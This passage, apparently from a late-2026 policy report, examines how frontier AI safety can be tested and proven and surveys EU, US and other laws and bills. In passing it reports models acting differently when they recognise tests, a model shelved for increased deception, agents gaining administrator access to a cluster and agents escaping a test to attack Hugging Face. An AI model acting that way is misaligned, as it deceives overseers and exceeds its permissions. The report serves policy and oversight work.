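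Even one in 10,000 isn't very safe for a popular product. With the 100 million agent tasks a day imagined earlier, it would allow 10,000 attacks a day.

Tests of dangerous abilities usually involve far fewer trials. Anterola and colleagues list Claude Opus 4.6's chance of completing the simulated network attack as less than 5% because it failed all ten attempts. But ten failures show only that its chance was probably below 26%. They give a 95% interval of 3% to 56% for GPT-5.5, which succeeded in two of ten attempts.

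Running only a few attempts also makes it easier to avoid a threshold. Anterola and colleagues' proposed minimum in effect requires stronger safeguards as soon as a model completes the attack once. A model that succeeds 1% of the time has about a 10% chance of triggering that requirement in ten attempts, but a 95% chance in 300. A company that could choose the number of attempts would have a good reason to choose ten. Anterola and colleagues therefore want the number fixed in advance, and a regulator should also make it large.

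All of this assumes the trials resemble real use. OpenAI says an evaluation is most useful when its tasks match real ones in kind and length. If an agent goes wrong only after two days of work, 30,000 one-hour trials could all finish without a problem. Attackers cause a similar problem because they don't send random requests. Someone who has found a reliable jailbreak can use it repeatedly, even if ordinary requests rarely get past the safeguards.

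The bound also fails if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test, which some models do. Suppose a model recognises 99% of the trials as tests and never attacks in those. Then only about 300 of the 30,000 trials provide information about real use, and the bound rises from one in 10,000 to one in 100. If the model recognises every test, even a million clean trials would be no evidence about its behaviour elsewhere. Running more trials reduces errors due to chance, but not the error caused by a model behaving differently in tests.

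### What each demand would prove

Governments can ask developers for anything from a published report to a mathematical proof. Meeting the stricter demands would provide stronger evidence of safety, but developers can't yet meet most of them for frontier models.

| Demand | What it would prove | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | What the developer claims, and on what basis | Yes |
| Independent audit | That the claims match the developer's systems, records and practices | Yes for basic audits, not yet for the deepest |
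| Safety case | That the evidence supports a particular conclusion if the stated assumptions hold | Yes in early form, but less rigorously than in aviation |
| Numerical risk limit | That the chance of an accident, or the expected harm, is below a given figure | Only for a few well-measured threats |
| Mathematical guarantee | That a system can't break a stated rule in any situation the mathematics covers | Only for short programs and simple rules |

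Disclosure is the easiest requirement to meet, but companies have been slow to meet it. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite a transparency index on which AI developers averaged 40 out of 100 in 2025. Outsiders can notice gaps and contradictions in a published report, but they have to trust the company on anything they can't see.

An audit reduces the need for trust. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want auditors to examine individual models and also whole companies, including their security, their internal use of AI and how they make safety decisions. The listed contributors include Yoshua Bengio and Dean Ball, who disagree about a ban on superintelligence, though contributors don't necessarily endorse every claim.

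The paper defines four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice, in which auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second level, auditors see more confidential information and examine more of the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At the highest level, auditors could rule out any serious deception by the company. The two highest levels aren't technically or organisationally feasible yet.

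Audits also go out of date, because a company can change a model or the software around it within days. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each finding to come with its assumptions and to expire when those assumptions no longer hold. They also worry that an auditor that depends on a company's fees has a reason to be lenient, so they recommend a government-approved body to oversee the auditors, like the one that oversees accounting firms in the United States.

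AI companies may be the first to set common safety standards. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a body for safety standards by early 2027. Common standards would make the companies easier to compare, but a body the companies control couldn't oversee them independently.

A safety case goes further than an audit because the company has to argue that the system is safe enough. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the method to industries where failures can kill people. Belfield proposes eventually requiring a safety case before a large training run starts and letting regulators refuse permission, as they can for rocket launches and some biological experiments.

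OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and admits they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings new complexity. thezvi isn't sure the proposal would be enough, but thinks it would be far ahead of current practice if OpenAI fully carried it out.

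A safety case is most likely to go wrong in its assumptions. Suppose a company argues that an agent can escape only by getting through three barriers, each of which fails 1% of the time. If the barriers fail independently, one escape attempt in a million succeeds. But if one attempt in 1,000 uses a stolen administrator password that opens all three, the real rate is about one in 1,000. Such a failure is plausible, since OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to a research cluster in July. Reviewers should therefore spend much of their time looking for a single weakness that defeats several safeguards.

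With a numerical limit, the company has to state how large the remaining risk is. Aguirre says a guarantee should consist of a probability and a reason to believe it, as in other fields where failures are dangerous. For deliberate misuse, Anterola and colleagues calculate:

expected harm = N × P × h

Expected annual harm is N × P × h, where N is the number of attempted attacks a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds and h is the harm from each success. The harm due to AI is the difference between expected harm with AI and without it. For example, if AI raised the number of attempts from 1,000 to 1,500 and their success rate from 2% to 4%, with each success causing $5 million in damage, expected annual harm would rise from $100 million to $300 million.

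Anterola and colleagues estimate, using their own inputs, that public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year to the damage from cybercrime, which they put at about $500 billion without AI. Restrictions on access would have to remove more than 98% of the exposure to keep the added damage below $1 billion.

They don't claim much precision for these figures. Most of the inputs are their own assumptions, and the $500 billion figure could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The estimate also leaves out how AI helps defenders. For biological weapons, they found the evidence too thin to produce a number. A legal limit on such numbers would currently depend on whatever assumptions the company and its regulator could agree on. Still, the calculation is useful because it shows which measurements are missing.

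The most demanding standard would be a mathematical guarantee. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which Tegmark co-authored, sets out this approach. As Aguirre describes it, engineers would build a program and formally prove that it has a certain property, such as that a human can always shut it down. Unlike a test, a proof covers every case, so it doesn't matter whether the system recognises that someone is examining it.

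Aguirre says engineers can already prove simple properties of quite short programs. He hopes AI will let them prove much more, starting with programs that surround a model and restrict what it can do. Proofs about those programs seem more achievable than proofs about the model itself, which has hundreds of billions of parameters that nobody wrote or fully understands.

Even a correct proof covers only what engineers have described mathematically. They might prove that a program never opens an internet connection unless an operator approves it. The proof wouldn't show that the chip works as designed, or that the model can't persuade the operator to approve. Proving that a program won't harm people is harder still, because someone would have to define harm precisely and describe how the program's actions affect the world.

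Aguirre would nevertheless demand something close to a guarantee for the most powerful systems. He sorts models by whether they are strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence. A model that is strong in two would need a safety case and independent audits before release. A model that is strong in all three would also need approval of a safety plan before training, and its developer would have to guarantee that the risk of major harm stays below an authorised level. Today's best agents are arguably strong in all three already. Nobody can give such a guarantee for them, so his rules would in practice forbid their release, as Tegmark's would forbid the release of superintelligence.

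### False assurance

Some critics of testing fear that weak tests are worse than none, because a company or government may relax once a model has passed. This can happen even with a fairly good test. Suppose one model in ten is dangerous, and the test catches 60% of the dangerous ones. About 4.3% of the models that pass are still dangerous. Suppose also that every dangerous model would cause harm without a safeguard, and that the safeguard cuts that chance tenfold. A company that runs no tests but keeps the safeguard faces a 1% chance of harm per model. A company that drops the safeguard when a model passes faces a 4.3% chance of harm from that model.

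But with the same numbers, if the company runs the test and keeps the safeguard, the chance falls to about 0.4%, less than half of what it would be without the test. The harm from false assurance comes from what people do after a clean result, which a standard can control. The standard could forbid a company to weaken its safeguards because of one passed test, and allow it to widen access only in stages.

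Tests are also much better at revealing danger than at ruling it out. If a model completes an attack once, it is capable of that attack, but ten failed attempts are only weak evidence that it can't do it. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly because internal tests showed more deception than in the previous model. Those tests were useful, though a better result wouldn't have proved the model safe. A regulator should therefore give a failed safety test more weight than a passed one.

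The reply is weakest for loss of control, because nobody knows whether tests catch 60% of dangerous models or 5%. For that risk, a standard would have to rely more on measures that don't depend on the model's good behaviour, such as training without internet access, restricted permissions and logs that agents can't alter. Inspectors can check whether a company has these measures in place, but not yet whether they would hold against a system much more capable than those used to test them.

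## What governments require and propose

No government requires a developer to prove that a frontier model is safe before training it. The laws passed so far mostly require disclosure, which is the easiest demand for a company to meet. The European Union can also test a model itself and keep it off the market. Three US states have frontier safety laws, but Congress has not passed one.

| Law | Who has duties | What they must test or disclose | Who checks | Maximum penalty | Can it stop a release? |
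|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (enforceable since August 2026) | Developers of general-purpose models, with the strictest duties above 10²⁵ FLOP | Test with outside experts, reduce serious risks, monitor models after release, report incidents | The Commission's AI Office, with outside experts if it wants them | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Yes, in the EU |
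| California's SB 53 (since January 2026) | Developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP, with most duties only for large companies | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, report critical incidents | State attorney general, no required audit | $1 million per violation | No |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large frontier developers | Much the same as in California | State authorities, no required audit | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations | No |
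| Illinois's SB 315 (audits from 2028) | Large frontier developers | Much the same, plus a yearly compliance audit | Independent auditors | Civil penalties | No |

### Europe's powers and their first use

The AI Act requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP to assess and reduce serious risks, monitor the models after release and report serious incidents. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner in charge, as saying that very capable models also need testing by outside experts. A Code of Practice explains how to meet the Act's requirements. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, signing the code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to comply in some other way.

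The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A fast-growing company could absorb a fine of 3%, which is about eleven days' revenue, but losing the European market would probably hurt it much more. Under the AI Act's *Article 93* (European Commission), the Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also act before it opens formal proceedings. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows it to keep a model off the market if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and initial evidence that the company has broken the Act.

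The same regulation gives inspectors stronger rights than companies have given the evaluators they invited in. The Commission can demand a model's parameters, access to the machines it runs on and every kind of access that employees have. It can also make the company switch off logging that would show what the inspectors were doing. METR, by contrast, had to accept Anthropic's redactions. When the Commission appoints outside experts, it must consider whether they had contracts with any developer in the previous 12 months. This protects their independence but could count against some of the few people with relevant experience, since METR and Transluce have both recently worked inside AI companies.

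So far the Commission has only asked questions. Its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information on 24 August. It asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents in October and sent both companies further questions on 6 November. Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She also said that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January.

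Those proceedings would raise the question of whether the Act covers a model that a company is still testing. Some lawyers think it applies only to models already on the market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who says the rules don't apply during testing, but do apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. If courts accept this reading, the Commission could punish a company for a model's escape but would have little power over the test that led to it. Bloomberg's sources suggest the broader argument that the incidents show a failure to assess risks during internal research.

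The AI Office may also have too few staff to use its powers fully. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have* cites a Pour Demain report that found the office's projected staff and budget inadequate. The report recommends having at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models.

### What the states require

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and review it every year. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, a developer must also publish a report before releasing a new frontier model, covering the model's abilities, intended uses and catastrophic risks. The developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office, or 24 hours if the public is in imminent danger.

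Under SB 53, the attorney general can seek a penalty if a large developer breaks its own published framework, so the company's promises are not entirely voluntary. But the company writes the framework and can change it. SB 53 was already in force in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. For such a change, the law requires only that the company publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

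SB 53 also defines a critical incident narrowly. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, so the attack on Hugging Face probably didn't qualify on that ground. It might have qualified under a separate provision on models that deceive their developers, but only if the deception showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

SB 53 would also not require reports on most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026. They used less than the law's compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, even though some advanced the frontier. The EU's threshold is ten times lower and probably covers more of them.

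New York's RAISE Act is similar to California's law. Illinois goes further by requiring a yearly independent audit of whether a company follows the rules. Connecticut has a narrower law on internal risk reporting and whistleblower protection, according to Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie. No company seems to have been fined under any of these state laws yet. California's suit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident may show how far the state can go, but the case could take years.

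### China and Britain

China comes closest to requiring approval before release. Under rules in force since 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. The authorities can therefore hold back a chatbot, but they look mainly at its content, including whether its answers are politically acceptable. The rules don't cover a model that a company uses only for its own research. Britain's AISI has some of the best testers of dangerous abilities in any government, but it depends on agreements with developers, and no British law lets it demand a model or stop a release.

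### Federal power without a federal law

The US government has already stopped access to a frontier model without a law written for that purpose. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block*, Anthropic halted access to two models on 12 June because of restrictions under export-control law. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and customers regained access the next day.

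The episode weakens the claim that nobody in the United States can stop a dangerous model. But export controls exist to keep sensitive technology out of foreign hands, and they don't set a safety standard that models must meet. *Frontier AI Framework* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), objects that the administration "regularly" prevents releases using "unspecified criteria". The June case is consistent with the complaint about criteria, but one case doesn't show that the administration regularly prevents releases.

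Other federal safety measures are mostly voluntary. According to AP, Trump, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Elon Musk, Google's Sundar Pichai, Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang signed September's White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which relies on internal and external safety audits. The government also has a voluntary framework for evaluating models' cybersecurity risks but hasn't published it, so outsiders can't tell what the government tests for or what result would worry it.

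This arrangement should trouble both supporters and opponents of regulation, because a company that wants to comply can't read the rules in advance, and an official can treat two companies differently without explaining why. The politics have changed a great deal since 2023, when OpenAI advocated licences for powerful models. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that the federal government has since opposed state attempts to regulate frontier AI.

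### The main bills in Congress

| Proposal | Stage in December 2026 | Outside check | When the government could stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in July, under revision | Yearly audits, plus licensed verifiers for the largest developers | When it poses an imminent catastrophic risk |
| SAFE AI Act | Outline only | Yes, details undecided | When it poses a serious and immediate danger |
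| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Introduced in September | New federal agency | Always for superintelligence, and until new rules exist for other advanced AI |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Private draft | Registered evaluators | When a judge agrees that it poses an imminent risk above a set level of harm |

**The FRONTIER Act** is the most detailed. It grew out of a draft of nearly 300 pages called the Great American AI Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released in June. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three levels of duties:

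- Every developer of a model above 10²⁶ FLOP would publish a report on each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents.
- A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit.
- A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending over three years would also hire a licensed verifier with access to unredacted records at any time.

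The Foundation for American Innovation explains that the yearly audit checks whether the company follows its framework, while the verifier judges whether its safety measures are good enough. The distinction matters because a company could follow a weak framework perfectly. The bill also lets the Commerce Department set minimum requirements for the frameworks.

A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use, initially for up to 45 days and then for renewable periods of up to 90 days. The company could challenge the order, and the Secretary would have to justify it. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, ten times the maximum daily penalty for breaking the bill's other main rules. This power covers the period before release, which most company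 promises and the Commission's reading of European law handle poorly.

In the U.S. House of Representatives' bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), "good enough" means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large both are. Companies have a reason to get a similar calculation wrong, but under the bill an independent verifier would do it. Tegmark wants a stricter standard, under which a company must show that its product won't cause certain disasters, whatever its benefits.

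FRONTIER defines reportable incidents more broadly than California does, and includes loss of control even if nobody is hurt. The commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* says companies would have 72 hours to report an incident, down from 15 days in the June draft, but objects that the government could "still only act on large events". OpenAI would have had to report the Hugging Face attack, and perhaps the message board that its staff saw in May. However, OpenAI did not recognise what it had seen, and a reporting duty helps only if the company does.

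Under this bill, a large event is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. That definition could leave out harm that builds up gradually. For example, the $68 billion a year in added cybercrime that Anterola and colleagues estimate could come from 13,600 attacks that each cause $5 million in damage, all far below the threshold.

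The bill also lets the Commerce Department raise the compute threshold but not lower it, so the threshold would miss a growing number of dangerous models as training methods become more efficient.

**Anthropic's draft bill**, which Politico first reported in October, similarly limits the government's power to stop a model. The government could block a model only to address a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of damage above $1 billion. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, only the Commerce Department could ask for a suspension, and only a federal judge in Washington could order it.

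The bill described in Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) would require developers to test their models, report major incidents and protect whistleblowers. Registered outside evaluators would review each developer regularly. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. This only partly addresses Brundage and colleagues' worry about auditors who depend on a company's fees for their income.

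Anthropic has an obvious interest in the rule requiring a judge's approval. Under its bill, the Commerce Department probably could not have suspended Anthropic's models in June without going to court. The rule protects companies from arbitrary orders, but it could also cause delays. If a court took a week to decide, that would be longer than OpenAI's agents spent breaking into Hugging Face.

The bill also seems narrower in one respect than the policy framework Anthropic published in June. Quartz (2026) lists AI that speeds up its own development among the framework's four risks, but the reported grounds for a suspension don't include it. The framework has one clear advantage over FRONTIER, which is that it would cover models above 10²⁵ FLOP. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than FRONTIER.

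**The SAFE AI Act** has no legal text yet, only an outline that Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published on 19 November. The act would require safety frameworks and incident reports, fine violators and let the government stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Senator Warner's separate proposal for federal testing of AI models has the same name. Maloy, a Republican, says companies should show that they have "done their homework" before their most powerful systems go into wide use. Depending on the details, that could mean something close to a safety case or little more than a published report.

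The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act goes much further. According to Sanders and Casar's summary, it would ban systems that match or exceed human cognitive abilities across "a broad range" of tasks, as well as systems capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. Other advanced AI development would pause until a new cabinet-level agency had rules and a review process in place. People who broke the ban could be imprisoned for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

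This definition covers much more than the one in the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which describes AI that far outperforms all humans at essentially everything. A prosecutor could argue that today's best models already match people across a broad range of tasks. The sponsors may want the bill to cover those models, but a criminal law needs a clearer line. The bill would at least pause advanced development openly, while a strict safety-case requirement might do so less openly.

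Another bill comes closer to the drug-style approval that Tegmark wants for AI. In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed that the Energy Department test every model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP before its release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and parameters on request.

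In September 2026, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were working on a bill that would make developers design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and let the government block unsafe models. No text was public, and the negotiators disagreed about who should test the models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

### May the states go further?

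In the United States, federal law can override, or preempt, state laws. The original FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding their own requirements for catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports for frontier AI. Its sponsors aimed this clause at laws like those in California, New York and Illinois. Anthropic's bill would override some of the same laws, while the SAFE AI outline would set a minimum that states could exceed.

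There is a good argument for one national rule. A frontier model is the same in every state, so the strictest state effectively regulates it for everyone. If three states define a critical incident differently, a developer has to spend time on three legal questions during an emergency.

Supporters of state laws answer that the states have acted while Congress hasn't. In September, ARI (2026) and 19 other organisations, including the Future of Life Institute, asked the Senate to set a strong federal minimum and preserve the states' right to go further. They also asked that the government, not the companies, set the safety standards.

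Judging by current laws, the states would lose little under the original FRONTIER Act. It requires audits, which California and New York don't, and it adds emergency powers that none of the three states have. The danger is that Congress could pass the bill and then not update it for ten years, leaving states unable to fill the gaps as models changed. An expiry date would be one compromise. The June draft would have overridden state laws on AI models for only three years, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (2026). Congress would then have had to renew the override or let the states act again.

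Anthropic wrote in June that states should keep full authority unless there was a strong federal law. Its own draft bill fits that position only if the bill is strong enough, and Bullock's comparison raises some doubt that it is. President Trump has told federal agencies to challenge state laws that he says impede AI development. If a challenge succeeded and no federal law replaced the state law, there would be fewer binding duties than there are now.

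### After the November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. A bill normally needs 60 votes to get past a Senate filibuster, so even if every Democrat voted for it, it would need four Republicans. If Trump vetoed the bill, Democrats would need two-thirds of both houses to override him, which would take 11 Republican senators and up to 31 more votes in the House.

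Given those numbers, bills with support from both parties have an advantage. The FRONTIER Act has 11 co-sponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring. But Trahan is reportedly rewriting it to override only weaker state laws and to require disclosures and audits when AI helps to build new AI. Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. The new version would answer more of the critics' concerns, but it could lose some of the Republican votes it needs.

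Congress will have to start again on any bill it doesn't pass before new members take office in January 2027. AP reports that lawmakers still haven't agreed on the main ideas, on state law or on whether to create a Senate committee for AI. In its March legislative framework, the White House asked Congress to protect children, limit electricity costs, respect copyright, prevent censorship and teach people to use AI. A bill that combined some of these aims with safety rules might be less likely to face a veto.

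States may move sooner. Democrats took full control of six more state governments and now hold 30 governorships. New state laws could give companies a stronger reason to support a federal law, since they would want to avoid a different set of rules in each state.

### Conditions for entering a market

Countries without a leading AI developer can still set conditions for selling AI to their citizens. *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (LaForge and Orr, 2026) proposes that countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil and EU members require tests and independent audits before a model enters their combined markets. They could also share testing facilities and a system for reporting incidents.

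Countries have more leverage when they set the same requirements, because a company can ignore one small market. Suppose the required tests cost $200 million and each country's market would bring in $50 million in profit before testing costs. The company would stay out if only one country required the tests. If ten countries required the same tests and accepted the same results, the company would earn $500 million before testing costs and have good reason to comply.

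But market access gives governments leverage mainly over products. That leverage wouldn't protect a hospital in Brazil from an agent that escaped an internal test in California, or from a criminal who used the model in a country with no rules. The United States might also retaliate. Trump has already accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies.

More than 30 political leaders have endorsed a call for closer coordination and an international AI agency. LaForge and Orr want middle powers to agree on a shared agenda and clear limits for frontier AI before the Geneva AI Summit in June 2027. A summit declaration wouldn't be binding by itself, but countries could adopt common testing rules through their own laws without waiting for the United States or China.

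### Which risks the rules would reach

The laws and the main proposals deal best with catastrophic misuse and loss of control. The European Commission must now supervise these risks and has some of the means to reduce them, though its authority over internal testing is uncertain. In the United States, state laws require developers to disclose what they do but don't give any official the means to stop a dangerous model. FRONTIER would fill much of that gap by having verifiers assess the largest developers and letting the Commerce Department act on the verifiers' findings.

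None of the laws in force slows scaling, so they don't directly address the complaint that AI's capabilities are growing faster than people's ability to control it. They could still help close that gap if audits and incident reports reveal problems early enough. Only the Sanders-Casar bill would stop all advanced AI development.

Most economic harms would remain under other laws. McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the June draft would have left state rules on employment, privacy, consumer protection and financial services largely intact. This makes sense for electricity bills, which utility commissions already regulate. But it doesn't help a graduate who can't find work, since employment law mostly protects employees and job applicants. FRONTIER's definition of property damage also excludes losses in share value, so a stock market crash caused by failed AI investments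 wouldn't count as a catastrophe.

Courts and states would also still handle most chatbot harm to vulnerable users. FRONTIER preserves state laws that protect minors, and a series of separate deaths would probably never count as a single incident with more than 50 victims under its definition of catastrophic risk. The definition also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so it would not cover a lawful military strike that relied on a frontier model, no matter how many people it killed.
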